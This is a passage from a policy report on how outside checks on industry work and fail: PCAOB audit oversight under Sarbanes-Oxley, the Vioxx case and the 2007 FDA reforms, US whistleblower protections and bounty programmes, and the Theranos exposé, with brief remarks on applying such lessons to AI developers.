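In 2026 the changes came from the board itself. In June it proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it announced that it would close its office for investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The same month it published better inspection results for the six largest firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*), which could reflect better audits or less demanding inspections. Its 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), down from about $400 million in 2025.

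### Choices in drafting an outside check

Anyone drafting audit requirements, including those proposed for AI developers, has to answer the questions in this table.

| Question | Sarbanes-Oxley's answer | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the checker? | The company pays its auditor; listed companies and audit firms fund the board | The auditor still depends on its client |
| Who appoints it? | Independent directors choose the auditor; the SEC appoints the board | A new SEC chair can change the board's direction |
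| Who checks the checker? | The board inspects auditors, and the SEC oversees the board | Inspectors may later work for the firms they inspect |
| What does a false certification cost? | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison | Prosecutors must prove that the executive knew |

Congress could have stopped companies from paying their own auditors. In April 2002 the House voted 318 to 39 against having a government agency audit listed companies. That would have ended auditors' dependence on their clients, but the agency would have needed thousands of accountants and an annual budget from Congress. The board's fees protect it from yearly budget fights, although the 2025 bill showed that Congress can still take those fees away.

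Originally, the SEC could remove the board's members only for misconduct, but the Supreme Court struck down that rule in 2010. Erica Williams, who had led the board since 2022 and opposed its abolition, resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

Inspectors also need oversight. KPMG hired former board staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A waiting period before inspectors can join a firm they have inspected would reduce this risk, but it might make inspectors harder to recruit.

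An executive who certifies a report knowing that it is false faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison, and the higher maximum applies only to one who acts wilfully. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under this provision, although several of his former finance chiefs had admitted fraud and testified against him. The act also lets the SEC recover bonuses from the chief executive and finance chief when misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, and courts have held that this applies even if those executives took no part in the misconduct. A smaller penalty that doesn't depend on proving what someone knew may be easier to enforce.

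## Regulating a product after it is on sale: Vioxx

Unlike a listed company, which issues new accounts for audit every year, a drug company makes its case for safety mainly once, before the drug goes on sale, and the evidence can change afterwards. The 1938 drug law required companies to show the FDA that a drug was safe, and Kefauver's 1962 reforms required them to prove that it worked too. After approval, the agency had much less power. It could begin a slow legal process to withdraw a drug, but it could not order another safety study or dictate a new label.

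Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, was on sale in the United States from 1999 to 2004. About 20 million Americans took it.

### How the evidence of heart risk built up

Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to cause fewer stomach ulcers and less bleeding than older painkillers such as naproxen. The FDA approved it based on data from about 5,000 patients who had taken it. These data showed no increased risk of heart attack or stroke, according to the FDA's testimony to the Senate (Kweder, 2004, *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*).

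Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to confirm the benefit for the stomach. It randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to either naproxen or a high dose of Vioxx, 50 mg a day. There was no placebo group, because patients left in pain would have dropped out. The trial also excluded people taking low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts.

The results, published in November 2000, showed that Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems. But 20 of the 4,047 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks (0.5%), compared with 4 of the 4,029 on naproxen (0.1%). The journal article included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks, because the other three happened after Merck's cut-off date for heart data. The risk of a serious cardiovascular event was 2.37 times as high on Vioxx as on naproxen, according to *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*.

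Merck attributed the gap in heart attacks to naproxen, which it said protected the heart as aspirin does. To account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, while aspirin prevents perhaps a third at best. Chance may have widened the gap, since one group had only four heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right.

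The FDA and Merck did not agree on a new label until April 2002, 17 months after the results came out. The label described the heart findings under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings" section, and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose.

APPROVe, the trial that ended sales of Vioxx, tested whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* reports that the trial assigned 1,287 patients to 25 mg a day and 1,299 to placebo, for a planned three years. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo. The yearly rate was 1.50 events per 100 patients on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, a difference of about one extra event a year for every 140 patients. Merck told the FDA on 28 September 2004 that it would withdraw the drug, and did so two days later.

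The first report of APPROVe said the extra risk appeared only after 18 months. Merck used this claim in court against people who had taken Vioxx for less time. In 2006 the journal removed the claim because the paper had misdescribed the statistical test behind it.

Merck had monitored heart problems in both VIGOR, a stomach trial, and APPROVe, a bowel trial, but nobody had completed a large trial designed to measure what Vioxx did to the heart.

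### David Graham's estimate

David Graham was associate director for science in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, which monitors drugs after approval. After VIGOR, he worked with Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer and hospital group, on a study of 1.39 million patients' records. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* reports the results, based on 8,143 cases of serious heart disease. The odds of serious heart disease were 47% higher on lower doses of Vioxx than on Celebrex, a rival drug of the same type, and about 3.6 times as high on higher doses. Naproxen users had slightly higher odds than people who had stopped taking such painkillers, which undercut Merck's explanation of VIGOR.

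On 18 November 2004 Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He estimated that 30% to 40% of these people died (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

To make an estimate like this, researchers start with how many people took the drug and for how long, work out how many heart attacks they would have had anyway, and then apply the extra risk. Suppose a million people take a drug for a year and 10,000 of them would have had a heart attack without it. The drug causes 5,000 more heart attacks if it raises the risk by half, and 10,000 more if it doubles the risk.

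Graham's earlier report for the FDA had estimated nearly 28,000 extra cases by comparing Vioxx with Celebrex. He got the higher range by using the risks from VIGOR and APPROVe. He had good reason to think the first figure was too low, because comparing the two drugs misses any harm that both cause. But the higher range is also uncertain, because the two trials recorded few events and their patients may not have resembled ordinary users. "Tens of thousands" is easier to defend than either end of the range. FDAnews' *Up To 140,000 Serious Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study* reports that the study later appeared in the *Lancet* with an upper figure of 140,000.

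Kweder, the deputy director of the office that approves new drugs, gave the senators no figure of her own, but argued that it is hard to separate a drug's effects from those of smoking, high blood pressure or aspirin in studies of patient records. That is a fair objection to the Kaiser study, but Graham had taken his higher range from Merck's randomised trials, which largely avoid the problem.

Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, testified that the company had acted responsibly and withdrawn the drug promptly. Merck also said its earlier placebo trials had shown no excess risk. One of these, in patients with Alzheimer's disease, had found no increase in heart problems after 14 months.

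### When the whistleblower works for the regulator

Graham's main disclosure was about the FDA, since much of the evidence against Vioxx was already public. He said managers had pressed him to soften his conclusion that nobody should take the high dose, and had threatened to stop him presenting the study at a conference in France that August. Kweder said that colleagues had raised scientific questions and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily. Graham also said that a senior manager called his study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on 22 September, eight days before Merck withdrew Vioxx.

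He traced the problem to the way the FDA was organised. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and to act it had to admit its own mistake. His own office could only try to persuade the approving office.

Graham also criticised the agency's standard of proof, saying it treated a drug as safe until a study showed harm with 95% certainty. He compared this to calling a pistol unloaded unless 95 of its 100 chambers held bullets. The comparison misstates the statistics, because the usual test measures how surprising the data would be if the drug were harmless, not the probability that the drug is harmful. But Graham was right that the standard can let a dangerous drug pass as safe, since a small study can easily miss a real danger.

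An insider at a company can take evidence to its regulator, but Graham worked for the regulator, so the obvious place to go was Congress, which funds the FDA and sets its powers. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* reports that he was afraid of losing his job and consulted a whistleblower group first. Patients could sue Merck, which agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of their claims, but no lawsuit against Merck could give the FDA the power to order a study.

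### Why the law took nearly three years

Two weeks before the hearing, the FDA had announced that it would ask the Institute of Medicine, a respected independent body, to review its drug safety system. Graham told senators to expect nothing useful from the review. Meanwhile, in 2005, Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed a bill to create a separate centre for monitoring drugs after approval, but it did not pass.

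The institute's report came out in September 2006 and was more useful than Graham had predicted. It recommended that Congress let the FDA require studies, change labels and impose fines, and that companies be required to register their trials. It did not recommend splitting the agency. Legislators could now cite a panel that the FDA itself had asked for.

Congress also had a deadline, because the law that let the FDA collect fees from drug companies was due to expire on 30 September 2007. The fees, which began in 1992, fund much of the agency's review staff, and Congress must renew them every five years. Without them, the FDA would have had to lay off reviewers and companies would have waited longer for approvals, so the industry also needed the renewal bill to pass. Supporters of drug safety reform put their proposals in that bill.

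The Senate passed its version by 93 votes to 1 on 9 May 2007. Twelve days later, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published an analysis of 42 trials of Avandia, a diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline. They found that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. Many of the trials were available only on a results website that the company had set up to settle a lawsuit over another drug, which strengthened the case for making such websites compulsory.

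The evidence against Avandia came too late to affect the Senate's vote, but it probably made the House less willing to weaken the bill. That evidence was weaker than it seemed, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug after a re-examination of a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks.

President Bush signed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act on 27 September 2007, three days before the fees expired and 34 months after Graham's testimony.

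| Failure with Vioxx | What the 2007 act did |
|---|---|
| Nobody completed a large trial of heart risk, and the FDA could only ask for one | Let the FDA require follow-up studies |
| Agreeing a new label took 17 months | Let the FDA order label changes after a short period of talks |
| By Graham's account, the new label did not reduce high-dose prescribing | Let the FDA require a risk management plan, which can limit who may prescribe or dispense a drug |
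| Outsiders could not easily see all the trial results | Required public registration of most trials and posting of their results |
| The office that approved the drug also judged whether to act against it | Left both jobs in the same part of the FDA |

More than 30 years earlier, Senator Edward Kennedy had first proposed giving the FDA the power to require follow-up studies, according to Pink Sheet's *Long-Term Commitments*. The FDA used that power four times in April 2008.

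### Whether follow-up studies get done

Companies have finished many of the required studies, though often late. A 2026 analysis reported in RAPS's *Study* found that companies had completed follow-up studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found many studies overdue or behind schedule. Both findings can be true because a study that finishes years late can still count as complete.

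When a required safety study is delayed, patients can remain exposed to the danger it was meant to measure. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 over the objections of some of its experts. It required a safety study of 300 patients, but by the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled only 21. The agency has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused, and in April 2026 it proposed withdrawing approval.

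It is also unclear whether the act made the FDA quicker to spot safety problems. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a study of 560 drugs that found no overall change in the time from approval to the first safety action, though some kinds of action came earlier.

### Whether companies post their trial results

The act requires whoever runs a covered trial to register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and normally to post results within a year of completion. It does not cover phase 1 trials, which are the earliest.

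Companies complied very well when they wanted a drug approved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. The share with posted results rose from 10% before the act to 100% after it. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the public results database opened only in 2008. The publication record of disappointing trials is more informative. Before the act, 17 of 29 went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, this happened to only 1 of 6, a very small sample.

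Compliance is much worse across all covered trials. FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered and past their deadline had posted no results. An independent tracker's figure is 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026). The estimates differ partly because officials must study each trial's file to decide whether the law covers it.

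The two groups probably differ because the FDA can withhold approval from a company that is applying for it. The company must certify that it has followed the reporting rules, and it does not want to annoy the agency. A university, or a company that has abandoned a drug, usually has no application pending. Disappointing results are also most likely to stay hidden when a drug has been abandoned.

For those trials, the main penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day if the violation continues more than 30 days after a formal notice. A year's delay could therefore cost more than $3 million, but the FDA has never imposed the fine. It sent its first formal notice in 2021, fourteen years after the act. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight notices, none dated 2025, and no penalties. Campaigners had petitioned the agency to impose fines and send at least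 250 preliminary warnings a year. In 2024 it agreed to publish its warnings but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers to remind them to report results from some 3,000 trials. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing bad results. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), written by lawyers who advise such companies, attributes most cases to missed deadlines and staff turnover. If that is right, reminders should help a good deal, but they will do little about a company that is hiding something. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania said the agency should "just drop the hammer" and impose fines.

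The agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). It has limited staff for this work. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the agency as still recovering from the mass departures of 2025.

To avoid some of these problems, a disclosure law should make it easy to tell who is covered, so that officials can find violators without reading thousands of files. It should also tie disclosure to something the company needs, such as a licence or a grant, since an agency may hesitate for years before imposing a fine. If the regulator doesn't publish a compliance rate, outsiders will have to measure it, as the Oxford group behind the independent tracker does.

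### Attaching reform to a law that must pass

A fee law has an advantage for reformers over the spending bills used to pass meat inspection rules in 1906 and aircraft certification rules in 2020, because the regulated companies want it to pass and everybody knows years in advance when it will expire. Reformers can have their reports and draft bills ready before that date.

The companies can use the same deadline. They negotiate the fees and review targets with the FDA before Congress sees a bill, and legislators in a hurry tend to drop the most contested provisions. In 2007 they dropped a proposal to let the agency ban consumer advertising of a new drug for up to two years, and nobody revived the separate safety centre that Grassley wanted. Reformers would therefore benefit from deciding early which provisions to defend.

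The current fees expire on 30 September 2027, so campaigners for stricter enforcement have less than ten months to get their proposals into the next bill.

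## Protecting and paying the next whistleblower

Two days after Sherron Watkins met Kenneth Lay to discuss her warning about Enron's accounts, one of Enron's outside lawyers emailed the company advice on the risks of firing her. He noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron kept her on. The email became public, and senators cited it in 2002 when they added whistleblower protection to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

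Legislators who want people like Watkins to come forward have three main tools. A ban on retaliation lets employees claim compensation, or their old job back, after an employer punishes them. A secure reporting channel makes it harder for the employer to find out who reported. A bounty pays the whistleblower a share of the money the government recovers. With either a ban or a bounty, a whistleblower may wait years for any money.

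### How Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees

The act forbids listed companies from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing employees for reporting suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The employees need only have reasonably believed that the conduct was illegal. An employee who faces retaliation complains first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, which can order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. Either side can then appeal to an administrative judge, and the employee can go to federal court if the department takes more than 180 days to decide.

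Suppose a company dismisses an analyst for poor sales a month after she reports fraud. She has to show only that her report was a "contributing factor" in the decision, which it can be even if poor sales were the main reason. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is a high standard, so mixed evidence favours the analyst.

Congress first used this test in 1989, to protect federal employees. According to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Anand, Karlan and colleagues, 2025), Congress did so to overrule court decisions that had required whistleblowers to prove their report was a "significant" or "predominant" reason for the punishment.

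### Why few early complaints succeeded

Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* found that, despite this favourable test, employees won only 3.6% of the cases that OSHA decided in the act's first three years. They won only 6.5% on appeal.

In most of the appeals, judges never considered whether the employer had retaliated. Moberly, quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2008), says that judges found a legal defect in more than 95% of the cases before them. Some employees had missed the 90-day deadline, while others had reported misconduct that the act did not cover or worked for a company outside its scope. For example, judges often held that the act did not cover employees of a listed company's private subsidiary. In 2010 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and made clear that the act covers such subsidiaries.

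The success rate stayed low. By May 2011 OSHA had upheld 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). Those figures leave out settlements. Across all the laws that OSHA enforces, GAO found that about a fifth of the retaliation complaints closed in fiscal 2007 ended well for the whistleblower, nearly always through a settlement.

Many complaints were probably weak, since filing one is free and people who lose a job often feel wronged. But OSHA also investigated them badly. In an audit, the Labor Department's inspector general found that about 80% of investigations had missed at least one essential step (Safety+Health, *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*). A budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would leave OSHA with only workplace-safety retaliation cases, according to JD Supra.

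### *Digital Realty* and *Murray*

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers stronger protection than Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees can go straight to federal court, have longer to do so and can recover double their lost pay. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, tried to use the act after the company dismissed him. He had reported suspected violations to senior managers but not to the SEC.

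In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) notes that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, had argued for this reading because it would mean fewer lawsuits. But the ruling also gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before their employer can fix the problem, which companies generally don't want.

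The other important case began at the Swiss bank UBS, where Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent. In December 2011 he told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to skew his reports, and UBS dismissed him two months later. A jury awarded him $903,300.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict in 2022 because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for retaliatory intent. On 8 February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, the Court held that a whistleblower must prove that the report contributed to the punishment, but need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. An employer might dismiss someone for reporting fraud without feeling any hostility, for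 example because clients have complained.

Murray still didn't get his money, because a year later the appeals court threw out the verdict again. This time it objected to the trial judge telling jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. Claims Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Tossed Despite US Supreme Court Win* (2025) reports that he also lost $1.77 million awarded for legal bills. His lawyers say eight other federal appeals courts accept the definition that the New York court rejected. In November 2025, almost 14 years after UBS dismissed him, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

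### Secure reporting channels

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the audit committee of every listed company to let employees report accounting concerns anonymously. Many companies use a hotline run by an outside firm. In a 2020 study of more than 1,000 American companies, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies whose employees used these systems more tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements later. The hotlines may not explain all of the difference, because well-run companies may attract more reports.

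Whistleblowers can also report to the SEC anonymously if a lawyer files the tip for them. Some employers try hard to identify anonymous whistleblowers. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 over his attempts to identify the author of an anonymous letter.

### Four bounty programmes

| Programme | What prompted it | Law | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
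| False Claims Act | Fraud by army suppliers in the Civil War, and by defence contractors in the 1980s | 1863, strengthened in 1986 | Usually 15–30% of what the government recovers |
| Tax | An official audit of an older, weaker scheme | 2006 | Usually 15–30% of what the government collects, if more than $2 million is in dispute |
| SEC | Bernard Madoff's fraud | 2010 | 10–30% of what the government collects, if penalties exceed $1 million |
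| Car safety | General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags | 2015 | 10–30% of what the government collects, if penalties exceed $1 million |

The False Claims Act is unusual because it lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, in a *qui tam* suit. *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026) sets out the procedure. The whistleblower files the suit in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue the case alone. A company that loses the case owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties, so a supplier that overcharged by $10 million could owe more than $30 million.

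Congress cut the rewards in 1943, after people filed suits that copied criminal charges the government had already brought. It raised them again in 1986, when the Pentagon's overpriced hammers and toilet seats were in the news. Whistleblowers filed nearly 1,300 suits in fiscal 2025.

The best-known tax case came after the law was passed. In 2007 Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, told American officials how the bank helped its clients hide money. UBS paid $780 million in 2009. Birkenfeld went to prison for his own part in the scheme, and in 2012 the tax authority paid him $104 million.

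### Madoff and Markopolos

Harry Markopolos worked for a Boston investment firm whose managers asked him to copy Bernard Madoff's steady returns. He concluded that the returns were impossible. Madoff said he used stock options to limit his losses, but Markopolos calculated that too few of those options existed for a fund of that size. He first took his evidence to the SEC in 2000. In 2005 he sent the agency a long memo arguing that Madoff was probably running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

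The SEC investigated Madoff and closed the case without finding the fraud. He confessed to his sons in December 2008, when he could no longer pay his investors. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992, and that its staff had never checked with an outside party whether he was making the trades he reported.

At the time, the SEC could pay bounties only for insider trading, and in about twenty years it had paid less than $160,000 in total. Markopolos pointed out in his memo that he would get nothing if Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. He reported it anyway, so a bounty would not have solved the main problem, which was that the SEC did not act on good evidence. Dodd-Frank, which became law 19 months after Madoff's arrest, therefore required the SEC to set up an office to deal with whistleblowers, in addition to creating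 the new bounty.

### The Hyundai engineer

In 2014, General Motors began recalling cars because some of its ignition switches could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. The company had known this for about a decade, and the fault caused at least 124 deaths. Congress created the bounty for car safety whistleblowers in 2015.

Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, told the American car-safety agency in 2016 that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were not recalling enough cars with engines that could seize up or catch fire. Hyundai fired him, accusing him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 the two companies agreed to penalties of $210 million, but only $81 million was an immediate cash payment. In November 2021 the agency gave Kim the maximum award of 30% of the cash, or just over $24 million. It did not issue final rules for its whistleblower award programme until December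 2024.

### What an SEC award is worth

Suppose a whistleblower's information leads the SEC to impose a $50 million penalty, and the company pays it in full. The award must be between $5 million (10%) and $15 million (30%). The SEC sets the percentage based mainly on how useful the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. At 20%, the award would be $10 million, and two whistleblowers on the same case would have to share it. When 30% would be $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30%.

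The percentage applies to what the SEC collects. If the company pays only $20 million before going bankrupt, the range falls to between $2 million and $6 million. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had substantially advanced an investigation, but paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It turned down 275 others. The year before, it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). One case can account for much of the difference between years, since the largest award so far, in 2023, was $279 million.

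More recent figures suggest the programme may be getting less generous. The SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Wang (2026) reports in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* that by August total payouts were slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award was the smallest on record.

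### Who detects fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC only 7%.

In 82% of the cases that named the employee who came forward, that person said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. This figure probably overstates the risk for whistleblowers in general, because it leaves out people who stay anonymous, and they are less likely to suffer retaliation.

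Bounties seem to lead employees to expose much more fraud. Employees detected 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and they can therefore sue for a bounty under the False Claims Act, compared with 14% in other industries. The bounty may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in many ways and the study could count only frauds that somebody had discovered. An earlier draft by Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits.

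### Whether bounties deter fraud

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied the SEC programme's effect on companies' behaviour by comparing companies that the programme newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies that already faced similar lawsuits under state laws. They estimated that the programme cut accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies. Nobody can observe undetected fraud, so a study like this has to rely on indirect signs of it.

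Jetson Leder-Luis had better data for Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, because the government records every bill. He studied four kinds of fraud that whistleblowers had exposed through lawsuits, and compared Medicare's spending on the treatments involved with its spending on similar ones. The lawsuits recovered about $1.9 billion, and he estimated that they also saved nearly $19 billion over five years because other providers stopped making the same false claims. He chose large, successful cases, so the average lawsuit surely saves much less.

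Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) found that fraud cases involving a whistleblower had higher penalties and longer prison sentences. Most of these cases predate the SEC bounty, so they are evidence that whistleblowers are valuable, not that paying them works. Whistleblowers may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which could explain some of the difference.

### Objections to paying whistleblowers

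Critics worry that bounties attract false or worthless tips. In fiscal 2025, two people sent the SEC about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips it received. But a false tip earns nothing unless it leads to a large penalty. The SEC can also permanently bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in fiscal 2025.

Most whistleblowers report internally before going to the government, despite companies' objection that awards will encourage employees to skip that step. About 80% of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had reported internally first, according to figures that the Congressional Research Service cites. The SEC can increase an award for reporting internally. It also treats a tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report, provided the employee contacts the SEC within 120 days, so employees can try the company first without losing priority to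 someone who contacts the SEC in the meantime.

An employee might also let a fraud grow to collect a share of a larger penalty. The SEC can reduce awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025. It reduced four more awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Paying such people is hard to defend as fair, but they often have the best evidence.

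In July 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's regulatory arm advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. After studying the American programmes, they said they had found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. They also feared that rewards would encourage malicious reports and let defence lawyers attack paid witnesses in court. The regulators instead made banks improve their internal whistleblowing channels and put a senior person in charge of them.

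Their point about witnesses is fair, as Richard Scruggs's payments to Merrell Williams showed in the tobacco case. But their claim about the evidence was too strong even when they made it, because the comparison between health care and other industries had appeared four years earlier, and the later studies weaken the claim further. Other British agencies have since become more supportive of rewards. The competition authority raised its maximum reward from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. In 2024 Nick Ephgrave, then director of the Serious Fraud Office, called for paying whistleblowers, and in November 2025 the tax authority began offering them 15% to 30% of the tax it recovers in large cases.

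### The constitutional challenge to private suits

In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the False Claims Act's *qui tam* suits, which whistleblowers bring on the government's behalf, violate the US Constitution. She reasoned that a whistleblower who brings such a suit acts as a federal officer, and that nobody had appointed this one as the Constitution requires. No other court had ruled these suits unconstitutional.

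An appeals court reversed her decision on 1 September 2026. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* explains that the court did not consider whistleblowers officers, because their role ends with the case. But the court sent the case back for the judge to consider two other arguments based on the president's power to carry out the law. Similar challenges are before two more appeals courts. Three Supreme Court justices said in 2023 that there were substantial arguments against these suits, although in May 2026 the Court declined to take up the question.

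Supporters reply that the first Congress, which included several framers of the Constitution, passed laws with similar provisions. They can also point to the government's control over the suits. Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, brought a suit challenging the integrity of the trials. The government first declined to join the case, then stepped in to end it, arguing that her claims lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy. In November 2026 Willett and two other judges upheld the dismissal. That control makes the suits easier to defend as constitutional, but it also lets an administration end a case it finds inconvenient.

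A ruling against private suits would not directly affect the SEC, tax or car safety bounties, because the government brings those cases itself.

### No violation, no bounty

A bounty is a share of the penalty a company pays for breaking the law. Kim could collect one because American law already required car makers to report and recall dangerous cars. Frances Haugen gave the SEC thousands of pages, but there was no penalty against Facebook from which to pay her. An employee who reports a danger that no law forbids can't receive a bounty, which is a particular problem for AI. The ban on retaliation in Sarbanes-Oxley has a similar gap, because it protects employees who report fraud but not those who report danger in general.

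Legislators can close part of this gap by protecting anyone who reasonably reports a serious danger, even if the danger breaks no law. Paying these whistleblowers is harder because there is no penalty on which to base the reward. A government could offer fixed sums from a public fund, but officials would have to judge how much a warning was worth. It is usually simpler to create the legal duty first, with a fine large enough that a share of it would make reporting worth the risk to the whistleblower.

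## Why some exposés lead to little regulation

A newspaper published the Theranos whistleblowers' account, inspectors confirmed serious problems and the company's two leaders went to prison, but the gap in the rules on blood tests stayed open. Two other famous exposés also led to less regulation than many people expected. Congress could not agree on a privacy law after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It passed a law on company ownership after the Panama Papers, but the Treasury later exempted nearly every company the law covered.

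### How Theranos came apart

Theranos began offering blood tests in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013, promising fast and accurate results from a drop of blood. *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025) recounts that the company only ever ran twelve kinds of test on its own device, the Edison. During demonstrations for investors, the device in front of them only appeared to work, while staff secretly ran some of their samples on other companies' machines.

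Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, both recent graduates, saw the problems with the Edison device while working at Theranos. Tyler Shultz said the company routinely threw out inconvenient values when it compiled reports on the device's accuracy. According to KQED's *Theranos Whistleblower Was George Shultz Grandson*, he complained first to Elizabeth Holmes and later, under an alias, to New York State. He and Cheung also spoke to his grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board, but Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial* reports that the elder Shultz dismissed their concerns. Cheung and Tyler Shultz both left the company in 2014.

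John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* started investigating Theranos in early 2015, after a pathologist who wrote a blog gave him a tip. He later said he could not have broken the story without Cheung, Shultz and Adam Rosendorff, according to Dark Daily's *Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz Celebrates Former CEO Elizabeth Holmes Guilty Verdict* (2022). Rosendorff had run the company's laboratory.

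Theranos pressured all of them. Its lawyers accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and pushed him to name other sources, and private investigators followed him. Shultz and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. A man waited in a car all day at Cheung's new workplace to hand her a threatening letter from David Boies, Theranos's lawyer (BNN Bloomberg (2021)). Holmes also appealed to Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the *Journal*'s parent company and had invested about $125 million in Theranos, but he declined to interfere.

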